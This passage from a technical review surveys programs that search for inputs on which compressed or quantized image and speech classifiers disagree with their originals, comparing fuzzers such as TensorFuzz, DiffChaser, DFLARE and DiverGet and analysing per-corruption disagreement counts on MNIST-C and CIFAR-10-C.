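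Using one build for both counts makes the comparison fair for that build, but another calibration sample may give different numbers. Rane warns that a single build's disagreement rate could be off in either direction by as much as the rate at which two builds disagree with each other. That is a worst case, since two builds can disagree with the original on different photographs and still have equal totals. For the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50, the worst-case error would be 3.4 percentage points, so confirming a gap of one or two points between fog and blur would require several builds.

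## Programs that search for inputs on which the two models differ

The 8-bit image classifiers in Rane's tests disagreed with their originals on at least 2% of ordinary photographs. Disagreements are far less common on simpler image sets. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) counted these disagreements for three networks that TensorFlow Lite had converted to 8 bits.

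| Network | Images | Disagreements, training set | Disagreements, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | Handwritten digits | 83 of 60,000 (0.14%) | 9 of 10,000 (0.09%) |
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 23 of 60,000 (0.04%) | 5 of 10,000 (0.05%) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 75 of 50,000 (0.15%) | 62 of 10,000 (0.62%) |

All three quantized networks have the same test accuracy as their originals to two decimal places, and the two versions of LeNet-5 give different answers on only five of the 10,000 test digits. But when Tian and colleagues altered 500 test digits with noise and blur, they found a disagreement starting from every one, so a developer who compared the models only on the unaltered digits might well be wrong to treat them as interchangeable. Few test images lie in the narrow region between the two models' decision boundaries, but noise and blur can push almost any image into it.

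Tian and colleagues argue that the two models rarely disagree on the test set because developers would notice the drop in accuracy from many disagreements and fix the conversion. This is only partly right, since newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones and leave accuracy unchanged. Large margins on easy test images probably explain the low number of disagreements at least as well.

Several research groups have written programs that start from a seed input, normally one on which the two models agree, and search for an altered version on which they disagree. The programs often cannot follow gradients, as an attacker would, because integer weights have no gradients and phone software usually returns only the final outputs. They therefore change the input at random, run both models, and use a score called a fitness function to choose which altered inputs to change further. The programs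 differ mainly in the score they use and the changes they can make.

### Searching for unfamiliar activations

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, a software testing method that feeds randomly altered inputs to a program and keeps those that run code that no earlier input reached. A neural network runs much the same code for every image, so *TensorFuzz* instead counts an input as new if its activations lie further than a set distance from all those recorded so far. Recording only the raw output scores, or the layer before them, often works well enough.

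TensorFuzz picks an image from its collection, favouring recent additions, and adds white noise to it. If the two models disagree on the noisy image, TensorFuzz records it as a disagreement. If the noisy image produces new activations, TensorFuzz adds it to the collection for further mutation.

The TensorFuzz paper compares a digit classifier trained with 32-bit numbers to a copy whose weights and activations were cut to 16 bits. The two agreed on all 10,000 test digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 from its value in the starting image, which is a lot if pixels run from 0 to 1, TensorFuzz found disagreements for about 70% of the images tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new ones. The paper's plot covers ten runs, so the 70% may rest on a small sample.

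In this experiment, TensorFuzz measured coverage only on the 32-bit model, and the coverage score did not direct the search towards disagreements. The program searched for inputs that produced activations unlike earlier ones and checked for disagreements as it ran.

*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) kept the idea of coverage but allowed many more mutations. The program can change an image's contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and individual pixels, or shift, scale, shear and rotate it. It searches for good settings of these mutations instead of altering pixels directly, so each candidate is a list of numbers, such as a brightness factor and a rotation angle. The program applies all the pixel changes in sequence, then makes separate copies with one geometric change each. It rejects any copy that scores too low on a standard measure of structural similarity to the seed.

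The fitness function adds 0.1 for each neuron that the altered image activates and its seed does not, and 1 for each neuron that no earlier input has activated. A metaheuristic then proposes new settings. Metaheuristics are general search methods that improve a group of candidates over several rounds without using gradients. Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven of them, including cuckoo search and particle swarm.

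The DeepEvolution paper compared its program with TensorFuzz on 32-bit and 16-bit networks, giving both the same number of attempts per seed. From 50 seeds, TensorFuzz found 8 disagreements and DeepEvolution found between 24 and 71, depending on the metaheuristic. From 100 seeds, TensorFuzz found 17 and DeepEvolution found between 66 and 136. Changing DeepEvolution's search algorithm nearly tripled the count from 50 seeds, even though the networks, mutations and number of attempts stayed the same. DeepEvolution's advantage over TensorFuzz can't show that rotation or brightness separates the models better than noise does, because the two programs also use different search algorithms and scores.

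### Searching for near ties

A small numerical error changes the answer only when the margin is small, so *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) searches for inputs with small margins. It tries to minimize a fitness function called k-uncertainty, which is the highest raw score minus the score k places below it. With k = 1, this is the raw-score margin. Minimizing it with a larger k brings the scores of several classes close together.

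DiffChaser uses a genetic algorithm, which works as follows.

1. Make a population of noisy copies of the seed (1,000 in the main experiments), with a limit on how far any pixel may move.
2. Score every copy, and stop if one of them makes the models disagree.
3. Keep the best copy. Replace each of the others with a child of two good copies, made by exchanging pixels between them and setting some pixels to random values.
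4. Return to step 2 with the new population.

If the scores of both models are available, half of the population minimizes the original's margin and the other half the quantized model's.

On both digit networks, k = 1 found more than twice as many distinct disagreements as other values, but on ResNet-20 the choice of k made little difference. Xie and colleagues also compared DiffChaser with TensorFuzz on networks with all weights cut to 16 bits, giving each program 120 seconds per seed. DiffChaser succeeded from all 100 seeds on every network. TensorFuzz succeeded from none of the seeds on LeNet-1, 2% on LeNet-5 and 40% on ResNet-20. Odena and Goodfellow had reported about 70% for TensorFuzz on a 16-bit digit classifier, so its success rate apparently can depend heavily on the network, time limit or settings.

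A second experiment tested models converted for phones, with 100 seeds and 180 seconds for each. It included conversions without quantization. The table gives the share of seeds from which DiffChaser found a disagreement.

| Network | TensorFlow Lite, not quantized | TensorFlow Lite, 8-bit | Core ML, not quantized | Core ML, 16-bit | Core ML, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 15% | 98% | 89% | 84% | 90% |
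| LeNet-5 | 18% | 99% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| ResNet-20 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unquantized Core ML versions disagreed with the originals almost as readily as the 8-bit ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that differences in software or hardware caused these disagreements. They ran Core ML on a MacBook and their other experiments on a Linux server, and floating-point results can differ slightly between machines. Once a search has made the top two scores nearly equal, a tiny difference can swap them. Rane's strict 32-bit conversions, made with other tools, matched the original on every ordinary input, so such disagreements may be very rare without a search.

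The Core ML columns are therefore very weak evidence about quantization. The TensorFlow Lite columns are stronger evidence, because the search rarely succeeded there until the weights were in 8 bits. Any search for quantization disagreements should also be run on the converted model before quantization, as a control, but most of the later studies didn't do this.

### Searching for a growing gap between the models

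Tian and colleagues object that k-uncertainty looks at one model at a time and ignores the difference between the two. Their own program, DFLARE, compares the models' outputs. Suppose both give an altered image x the same top label, the original with probability p_f and the quantized model with probability p_q. The fitness is

H(x) = |p_f − p_q| / δ + O(x), with δ = 0.001.

O(x) is 1 if the two models' lists of probabilities are unlike any from earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 counts as much as a probability gap of 0.001, so novelty matters only when two images have almost the same gap.

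A large gap between the two models' probabilities doesn't guarantee a disagreement. Two models that answer "frog" with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 have a gap of 0.19 and still agree. But the same raw-score error changes a probability most when two classes are nearly tied. With only two classes, a 0.1 change in the difference between their raw scores changes the top probability by about 0.003 at 0.97 and by about 0.025 at 0.50. Rewarding large gaps should therefore also lead the search towards inputs with small margins.

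DiffChaser tests a whole population in each round, while DFLARE makes one altered image at a time. DFLARE has six mutation operators: random pixel values, Gaussian noise, multiplicative noise, average blur, Gaussian blur and median blur. It ranks them by the share of uses that raised the fitness. It chooses the next operator with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method of random selection that here favours higher-ranked operators without excluding the rest. DFLARE draws an operator at random and uses it if it ranks at least as high as the previous one. If the operator ranks d places lower, DFLARE uses it with probability (5/6)^d, or 58% for an operator three places lower, and otherwise draws again.

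The following example, with invented numbers, starts from a handwritten 4.

| Step | Operator | Applied to | Original's answer | Quantized model's answer | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | none | | 4 (0.97) | 4 (0.96) | 10 | Starting point |
| 1 | Gaussian blur | Seed | 4 (0.71) | 4 (0.66) | 51 | Keep |
| 2 | Gaussian noise | Image from step 1 | 4 (0.74) | 4 (0.70) | 41 | Discard |
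| 3 | Average blur | Image from step 1 | 4 (0.49) | 9 (0.51) | not needed | Disagreement found |

In step 1, the blur widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.05. That gives 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, plus 1 because the outputs are new, and Gaussian blur moves to the top of the ranking. Suppose that in step 2 the program draws Gaussian noise and accepts it. The noise ranks two places below Gaussian blur, so the probability of acceptance is (5/6)², or 69%. The noise narrows the gap to 0.04, so DFLARE discards the result and returns to the blurred image. In step 3 it draws average blur, which it accepts automatically because average blur ranks higher than Gaussian noise. The second blur makes the original model's scores for 4 and 9 almost equal, and the quantized model's small error makes 9 score higher. The search stops after three queries, each of which runs one image through both models.

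### Results on 21 pairs of models

Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of original and compressed models. Twelve of the compressed models were quantized, six were pruned (small weights removed) and three were distilled (smaller networks trained to imitate the original). The team used 500 seeds per pair and a limit of 180 seconds per seed, with five repetitions. DFLARE found a disagreement from every seed, on average in 0.52 seconds and 25 queries. DiffChaser took 52 seconds and about 3,640 queries when it succeeded.

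The quantized pairs were harder than the overall average suggests. They took DFLARE about 0.87 seconds and 36 queries on average.

| Quantized network | Images | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser success | DiffChaser queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (TensorFlow Lite) | Digits | 84 | 99.4% | 5,812 |
| LeNet-5 (TensorFlow Lite) | Digits | 117 | 99.7% | 6,041 |
| LeNet-4 | Digits | 28 | 98.1% | 6,507 |
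| LeNet-5 | Digits | 28 | 98.5% | 6,663 |
| CNN | Digits | 25 | 99.5% | 6,451 |
| ResNet-20 (TensorFlow Lite) | CIFAR-10 | 30 | 99.8% | 2,324 |
| PlainNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 89.5% | 1,696 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 74.1% | 1,511 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 26 | 80.1% | 2,129 |
| Inception | ImageNet | 21 | 20.2% | 1,809 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 19 | 21.1% | 1,702 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 34 | 12.0% | 2,030 |

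DiffChaser's low success rate on ImageNet is probably due more to the 180-second time limit than to the models. It took about 160 seconds on average, and running a large population of photographs through a large network is slow.

Without the novelty term, DFLARE's average success rate fell to 83%, and its success rate on the two TensorFlow Lite digit networks fell to about 40%. Both models probably give the top class a probability close to 1 on a clear digit, so the gap between their probabilities stays close to zero whatever the mutation, and without the novelty term the search has no other signal to guide it.

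Shorter time limits lowered the success rate for some quantized networks. For PlainNet-20, with the whole CIFAR-10 test set as seeds, the rate fell to 77% at 15 seconds and 11% at 5 seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same pair of models took 0.47 seconds on average. With that average, at most about 3% of seeds could have needed more than 15 seconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its timings are less trustworthy than its query counts.

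DFLARE keeps pixels within valid values, but its published algorithm doesn't limit how far repeated mutations can move an image from the seed. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, the original model classifies an image as a great white shark, while the quantized model labels it "marimba", a musical instrument. Tian and colleagues defend their mutation operators as imitations of real faults, such as dirt on a lens. That may hold for a single mutation, but it is less convincing for a sequence of twenty.

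The researchers also adapted DFLARE to speech, using two quantized versions of Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which turns recordings into text. The mutations stretched the recording, changed its pitch or volume, or shifted it in time. DFLARE found a disagreement for all 500 recordings, with 6 to 8 queries on average. Disagreements are easier to find in this task, though, because a single differing word counts as one. In one case, the original model transcribed a word as "assumed" and the quantized model transcribed it as "summed".

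Ordinary adversarial examples are a poor substitute for these searches. In a preliminary trial, Tian and colleagues made adversarial digits with two standard attacks and ran them through three compressed models. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 made a compressed model disagree with its original, not much more than the 5 to 9 per 10,000 unaltered digits in the first table. Attacks that fooled the original evidently fooled the compressed model in the same way, at least on this easy task. But Bernhard and colleagues had earlier found that attacks transferred poorly to quantized models, so the rate must depend on the models and the attacks.

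### A search with realistic sensor faults

Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022), in *DiverGet*, applied the method to hyperspectral images, which record a scene in a hundred or more narrow bands of wavelength instead of three colours. Neural networks use them to classify land cover, sometimes on board a drone. With the help of two specialists, the researchers chose distortions that sensors or the atmosphere could cause:

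- lines, columns or regions in which some or all pixels are stuck at the lowest or highest value;
- striping, which alters the average and the spread of a line or column;
- lost wavelength bands, filled in from the neighbouring bands;
- Gaussian noise and scattered bright or dead pixels;
- rotation and zoom.

DiverGet searches over distortion settings, as DeepEvolution does. One list of numbers records which distortions are active, how strong they are and where they fall. The program discards an image if its peak signal-to-noise ratio is below 20 decibels. At that threshold, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel is 10% of the peak value.

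The researchers compared two fitness functions. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities. If Q and R are the two lists of probabilities and M is their average, it is

J(Q, R) = ½ [D(Q‖M) + D(R‖M)], where D(Q‖M) = Σ Q_i ln(Q_i / M_i).

J is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Like DFLARE's gap, it is only a proxy for disagreement. With two classes, if the original gives the first class a probability of 0.60 and the quantized model gives it 0.40, the models disagree and J is 0.020. If they give it 0.99 and 0.80, they agree, but J is larger, at 0.058.

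The second fitness function compares neuron activations in the two models. It divides each neuron's usual activation range into sections, records which section each neuron falls in, and gives higher scores to images for which the two models' sections overlap little. This function was less effective than the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The median share of generated images that caused a disagreement was between 1.0% and 9.8%, depending on the scene and the quantization method, compared with 8.2% to 22.5% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Neurons can evidently behave differently in the two models without changing the top answer.

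Haj Yahmed and colleagues also compared the search with random sampling of the same distortions. Much of the search's advantage came from producing more images that passed the 20-decibel check. For one network (SSRN, on an urban scene, with 8-bit post-training quantization), the models disagreed on 24.05% of the search's images and 1.07% of the random images, but 75.82% of the search's images passed the check, compared with 3.75% of the random images. If every counted disagreement had to pass the check, as the published algorithm requires, the models disagreed on roughly 32% of the search's valid images and 29% of the valid random images. Across all eight combinations of network, scene and quantization method, the search's disagreement rate was 22 to 168 times as high as random sampling's among all images, but only about 1.1 to 8 times as high among valid images.

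The paper concludes that quantization-aware training can be less robust to such distortions than post-training quantization. In the comparison with random sampling, the networks with quantization-aware training had more disagreements in three of the four pairings of network and scene, and fewer in the fourth, SSRN on the urban scene. The researchers appear to have compared each of these networks with its version from before the extra training, so rounding may not explain all of the disagreements.

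In a direct comparison, DiffChaser found inputs on which the two models differed when starting from 11% of the image patches on average. DiverGet did so from 41% with particle swarm optimization and 27% with a genetic algorithm. Both programs ran with a population of 10 for 25 rounds. DiffChaser's developers had used a population of 1,000, so the smaller population may have put it at a disadvantage.

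More recent work applies the same idea to other pairs of systems. *DiffGAN* (2024) generates images on which classifiers of similar accuracy disagree. It mentions compressed models as one use, but its experiments are about choosing between models. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) cites a 2025 project that models the arithmetic of graphics chips and generates inputs on which possible versions of that arithmetic give different results. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two precisions of a small language model as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but does not search for inputs that increase it.

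### Why these results don't rank kinds of mutation

A search can find only the disagreements that its mutations can produce. The five programs cover the families of input changes unevenly, and none adds fog or other weather effects.

| Program | Noise | Blur | Brightness or contrast | Geometric changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | White noise | None | None | None |
| DeepEvolution | Random pixel changes | Yes | Both | Shift, scale, shear, rotation |
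| DiffChaser | Three kinds | Three kinds | None | None |
| DFLARE | Three kinds | Three kinds | None | None |
| DiverGet | Gaussian, bright or dead pixels | None | Only through striping | Rotation, zoom |

The DiffChaser row follows the description by Tian and colleagues, who took DFLARE's six operators from DiffChaser. DiffChaser's own paper describes only white noise and random pixel values. Either way, DFLARE's 100% success rate doesn't show whether changes in brightness or displacement make the models disagree.

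None of the five papers reports disagreements by type of mutation, though the data must have existed, since DFLARE keeps a running score for every operator and DiverGet stores the full settings behind every disagreement it finds. Haj Yahmed and colleagues point out that simple statistics on those settings could show which distortions cause the most disagreements, but their paper doesn't report those statistics.

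Such a breakdown would be hard to interpret because the programs combine mutations. In the worked example, Gaussian blur brought the image closer to a tie before average blur produced the disagreement. Counting only the last operator would leave out Gaussian blur, while counting every operator in the chain would include both, even though either one might have been enough at greater strength. DFLARE's running score doesn't resolve this because it records how often an operator raised the fitness, not how often it led to a disagreement.

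In one experiment, Tian and colleagues replaced the ranking of operators with a random choice. DFLARE still succeeded from every seed and needed only about 5% more queries on average. This is weak evidence that the six operators work about equally well, because the ranking has little influence on which one the program picks. If the ranking never changed, the program would pick the highest-ranked operator about 20% of the time and the lowest-ranked about 12%, compared with 17% for each operator under random choice. Even large differences between noise and blur might hardly show up in such a test. Many searches also end before the program has tried each operator more than a few times.

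Another weakness of success rates as evidence is that they depend heavily on the search. DiffChaser's success rate on 8-bit TensorFlow Lite models was 98% to 100% in its inventors' tests but averaged 11% in tests by Haj Yahmed and colleagues. When the rate is 100%, as with DFLARE, it can't be used to distinguish between models or mutations.

The number of queries DFLARE needs to find an input on which two models disagree is a more useful measure of how much the models differ. Tian and colleagues changed between 10% and 50% of the weights in each of three networks by a tenth of their value, so they knew which versions differed most from the original. The more weights they changed, the fewer queries DFLARE needed, with correlations of about −0.97 on all three networks. They then pruned a VGG-16 network in 13 ways. The accuracy of the resulting versions differed by no more than 0.13 percentage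 points, but the number of queries clearly separated those with an early layer pruned from those with a late layer pruned.

The number of queries needed to find a disagreement could also be used to compare kinds of mutation. A program would search with one kind at a time, using the same seeds and the same pair of models. The mutations would have to be of comparable strength, because a heavy blur reaches a tie in fewer steps than a light one. Running the same search on a model that was converted but not quantized would show how many of the disagreements come from conversion alone.

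## Disagreements counted for each kind of image change

Test sets that each contain one kind of mutation are easier to interpret than search results, because each count covers a single kind of change and no program has searched for images that cause disagreements. Hu, Guo and colleagues counted disagreements separately for every set in MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C in *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, the 2023 version of their study. No later study seems to cover as many mutations.

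### How the researchers made the counts

The researchers trained two networks on each of four collections.

| Collection | Networks, with the original's accuracy | Ordinary test inputs | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 (98.62%), LeNet-5 (98.87%) | 10,000 | MNIST-C: 15 mutations, plus "Identity" |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-20 (87.44%), NiN (88.27%) | 10,000 | CIFAR-10-C: 19 mutations |
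| Wildlife pictures (iWildCam) | ResNet-50 (75.78%), DenseNet-121 (76.01%) | 8,154 | Pictures from other camera traps |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | LSTM (83.78%), GRU (83.14%) | 5,000 | Two sets of other reviews |

They converted each network to 8-bit integers and to 16-bit floating point, using both TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, and compared the four versions with the original. The two text networks have only three versions because TensorFlow Lite did not support 8-bit integers for them. The paper's total of 42 shifted sets includes the four ordinary test sets and the unaltered Identity digits, so only 37 sets have changed inputs.

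The disagreement counts for the digit images are out of 10,000 images per set. For CIFAR-10-C, the paper gives neither the number of images nor the severity. Each corruption in the full CIFAR-10-C has 50,000 images across five severities, but the paper must have used fewer. Under Gaussian noise, the 8-bit Core ML version of ResNet-20 lost 2.67 points of accuracy and disagreed with the original 499 times. On 50,000 images, that loss would mean 1,335 fewer correct answers, which would require at least 1,335 disagreements. The rates below assume 10,000 images per set.

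Hu and colleagues did not test converted models without quantization, so the experiment can't separate the effects of conversion from those of quantization. They ran the TensorFlow Lite versions on a server processor and the Core ML versions on a MacBook, and hardware can affect 8-bit results. Rane cites a 2026 study in which Shin ran one quantized model on seven classes of hardware and got identical 8-bit answers only where two devices shared the same integer routines. Hu and colleagues also don't say which of TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit modes they used, so it is unclear whether the activations had a fixed range.

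### Handwritten digits: fog first, then brightness, edges and translation

The table gives disagreement rates in percent. "TF" stands for TensorFlow Lite and "CM" for Core ML, followed by the number of bits.

| Mutation | LeNet-1, TF-8 | LeNet-1, TF-16 | LeNet-1, CM-8 | LeNet-5, TF-8 | LeNet-5, CM-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.42 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 3.21 | 1.20 |
| Brightness | 1.72 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
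| Canny edges | 1.72 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Translation | 1.59 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| Stripe | 1.13 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Scale | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Zigzag | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Motion blur | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Impulse noise | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Rotation | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Glass blur | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
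| Dotted line | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Spatter | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Shot noise | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Shear | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Unaltered | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For LeNet-1 quantized to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, fog produced 542 disagreements, compared with 14 on the unaltered digits. Brightness changes and edge maps produced 172 each, and translation produced 159. The difference between 172 and 159 could be due to chance, which can shift a count of that size by about 13 in either direction.

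The order of the image changes depends little on the network or the converter. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.96 between LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 under 8-bit TensorFlow Lite and 0.90 between the two 8-bit versions of LeNet-1. Fog ranks first in seven of the eight versions, counting the 16-bit Core ML versions that the table omits. The exception is the 16-bit Core ML version of LeNet-1, where no set has more than seven disagreements.

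Geometric changes differ too much from one another to be ranked as a single category. Translation caused the most disagreements on LeNet-1 (159), followed by scaling (102), rotation (62) and shear (22). The order was the same in five of the six 8-bit and TensorFlow Lite columns, and in all six, translation caused roughly six to nine times as many disagreements as shear.

These differences also depend on how strong Mu and Gilmer made each image change in MNIST-C. Their translation is severe, but for LeNet-1 quantized to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, it caused less than a third as many disagreements as fog, perhaps because the quantized and original networks often gave the same wrong digit.

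### Colour photographs: glass blur first, brightness near the bottom

| Mutation | ResNet-20, TF-8 | ResNet-20, TF-16 | ResNet-20, CM-8 | NiN, TF-8 | NiN, CM-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 5.59 | 1.68 | 7.54 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| Zoom blur | 4.15 | 1.25 | 3.92 | 8.83 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.43 | 1.06 | 4.99 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Elastic distortion | 3.42 | 0.84 | 3.02 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| Motion blur | 3.36 | 0.83 | 3.25 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
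| Shot noise | 3.02 | 0.79 | 4.09 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Impulse noise | 2.75 | 0.72 | 3.29 | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| Speckle noise | 2.69 | 0.70 | 3.98 | 6.31 | 0.65 |
| Saturation | 2.62 | 0.66 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Frost | 2.60 | 0.68 | 3.17 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| JPEG | 2.59 | 0.75 | 3.15 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Snow | 2.55 | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.98 | 0.66 |
| Pixelation | 2.51 | 0.61 | 2.39 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Contrast | 2.50 | 0.49 | 1.87 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
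| Fog | 2.36 | 0.45 | 2.12 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Spatter | 2.28 | 0.64 | 2.39 | 6.04 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian blur | 2.07 | 0.60 | 1.61 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 2.05 | 0.53 | 1.75 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Brightness | 1.90 | 0.51 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Unaltered | 4.56 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 5.14 | 0.45 |

Glass blur, which swaps pixels with near neighbours, caused the most disagreements in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 columns, again counting those that the table omits. The exception is NiN under 8-bit TensorFlow Lite, an unusual column discussed below.

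After glass blur, the order of image changes differs somewhat between the two converters. In the 8-bit Core ML version of ResNet-20, Gaussian noise (499 disagreements), shot noise (409) and speckle noise (398) come next. In the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version, zoom blur is second with 415, followed by Gaussian noise, elastic distortion and motion blur with nearly equal counts. The rank correlation between the two full orders is still 0.88. Between the 8-bit Core ML versions of ResNet-20 and NiN, it is 0.84.

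Blur is as mixed a category as geometric change. For ResNet-20, glass blur and zoom blur rank near the top in every column, while defocus blur and Gaussian blur rank near the bottom, so an average for "blur" would describe none of them. CIFAR-10-C has no translation or rotation. The most similar change it includes is elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image and ranks between fourth and tenth in the 8-bit ResNet-20 columns.

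Brightness changes caused the fewest disagreements in the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version of ResNet-20 (190) and the second fewest in the Core ML version (170), but they ranked in the middle for NiN at 16 bits.

### The order changes from digits to photographs

Seven mutations appear in both collections, so their rankings can be compared. The table ranks them by the number of 8-bit TensorFlow Lite disagreements, with 1 for the most.

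| Mutation | Digits (LeNet-1) | Photographs (ResNet-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 5 |
| Brightness | 2 | 7 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 2 |
| Impulse noise | 4 | 4 |
| Glass blur | 5 | 1 |
| Spatter | 6 | 6 |
| Shot noise | 7 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.32, and with the 8-bit Core ML versions it is −0.56. Seven kinds of image change are too few to show that the orders are opposed, but there is no sign of a common order. Brightness moves the most, from second place to last. Fog and glass blur nearly trade places, impulse noise stays in the middle, and spatter stays low.

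The images probably explain part of this. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so brightening or fogging them produces a grey background that never appears in the training images. Colour photographs already vary in brightness and haze. Glass blur scrambles fine texture, which matters more for telling a cat from a deer than a 3 from a 7.

The other likely reason is that the brightness change was mild. This would make sense of several columns in which the CIFAR-10 networks had about as many disagreements on brightened photographs as on unaltered ones. ResNet-20 under 8-bit Core ML, for example, had 170 on brightened photographs and 181 on unaltered ones. Stronger brightening could rank differently, so the counts don't show that brightening photographs generally causes few disagreements.

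### Do mutated images bring more disagreements?

Hu and colleagues report that shifted sets had more disagreements than the ordinary test set in 241 of 294 cases (82%). Their tables contain 300 such comparisons, and the shifted set has strictly more disagreements in 223 of them (74%). The share reaches 82% (246) only if the 23 ties, eight of which come from Identity, count as increases.

The result also varies by collection. Excluding Identity, mutated digits produced more disagreements than unaltered digits in 108 of 120 comparisons (90%), and mutated photographs produced more than unaltered photographs in 99 of 152 (65%). Most of the exceptions for photographs come from the two 8-bit TensorFlow Lite columns, where only 5 of 38 mutated sets have more disagreements than the unaltered set. In the ResNet-20 column of that pair, only glass blur produced more, with 559 disagreements against 456.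 In the other six photograph columns, 94 of 114 mutated sets (82%) have more disagreements than the unaltered set.

The count of 456 disagreements on unaltered images for ResNet-20's 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The same version has only 190 disagreements on brightened images, while the counts for brightened and unaltered images are nearly equal in the 16-bit TensorFlow Lite version (51 and 54) and in the 8-bit Core ML version. Tian and colleagues found only 62 disagreements on the same test images for their own 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version of a ResNet-20.

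In NiN's 8-bit TensorFlow Lite column, five sets have between 514 and 883 disagreements, and the other fifteen have between 51 and 164. The five are the unaltered set and the last four in alphabetical order: snow, spatter, speckle noise and zoom blur. Four of the five also have larger accuracy changes than any of the fifteen. None of the five stands out in NiN's other three columns. The alphabetical pattern suggests that something changed partway through the measurements, such as the converted model or how the program prepared the images, but the numbers are the only evidence for this.

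It's also unclear which counts would be wrong. The column is the same in the 2022 preprint by Hu and colleagues and in the published version, and the 514 appears again in a later table on their retraining experiment, where the retrained network has 371 disagreements. A single misprint is therefore unlikely. Hundreds of disagreements may be normal for this conversion, and then the fifteen low counts would be the unusual ones. Running all twenty sets through one converted model would show which counts are wrong.

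Until then, the comparison between altered and unaltered photographs is unreliable in these two columns. The order of the mutated sets in the ResNet-20 column seems more reliable, because it closely matches the order under Core ML.

### What the 16-bit versions add

The average number of disagreements per test set, including the unaltered sets, was as follows.

| Network | TF-8 | TF-16 | CM-8 | CM-16 |
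|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 103 | 41 | 33 | 3 |
| LeNet-5 | 69 | 32 | 28 | 1 |
| NiN | 232 | 53 | 58 | 9 |
| ResNet-20 | 295 | 75 | 307 | 19 |

For every network and converter, the 8-bit version disagreed with the original more often than the 16-bit version did. At the same number of bits, Core ML versions disagreed less often than TensorFlow Lite versions, except for ResNet-20 at 8 bits. On the two digit networks, TensorFlow Lite at 16 bits disagreed slightly more often than Core ML at 8 bits.

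On the unaltered photographs, the 16-bit TensorFlow Lite version of ResNet-20 changed 54 answers and lost 0.40 points of accuracy, so at least 40 of those changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This is suspicious because rounding to 16-bit floating point causes very small errors, which should change the answer only when two classes are almost tied, and should then correct about as many answers as they spoil. Some other difference between the original and the converted model may be responsible. Comparing the original with a converted but unquantized model would have revealed such a difference.

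Clipping, which happens when activations exceed their calibrated range, isn't needed to explain most of the effect of brightening on digits. A 16-bit floating-point model has no calibrated range, yet brightening raised the number of disagreements for LeNet-5 from 3 to 100 under 16-bit TensorFlow Lite, compared with a rise from 4 to 175 at 8 bits. On photographs, brightening has little effect and ranks near the bottom of the image changes.

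Comparing the 8-bit and 16-bit disagreement counts can also hint at which mutations enlarge the rounding errors. When errors are small, the number of disagreements is roughly proportional to the size of the errors multiplied by the number of images close to a tie. A mutation that only moves more images close to a tie should raise both counts by the same factor, so a higher ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit disagreements suggests that the mutation also enlarges the 8-bit errors. The table gives this ratio for TensorFlow Lite.

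| Network | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | All mutations except fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
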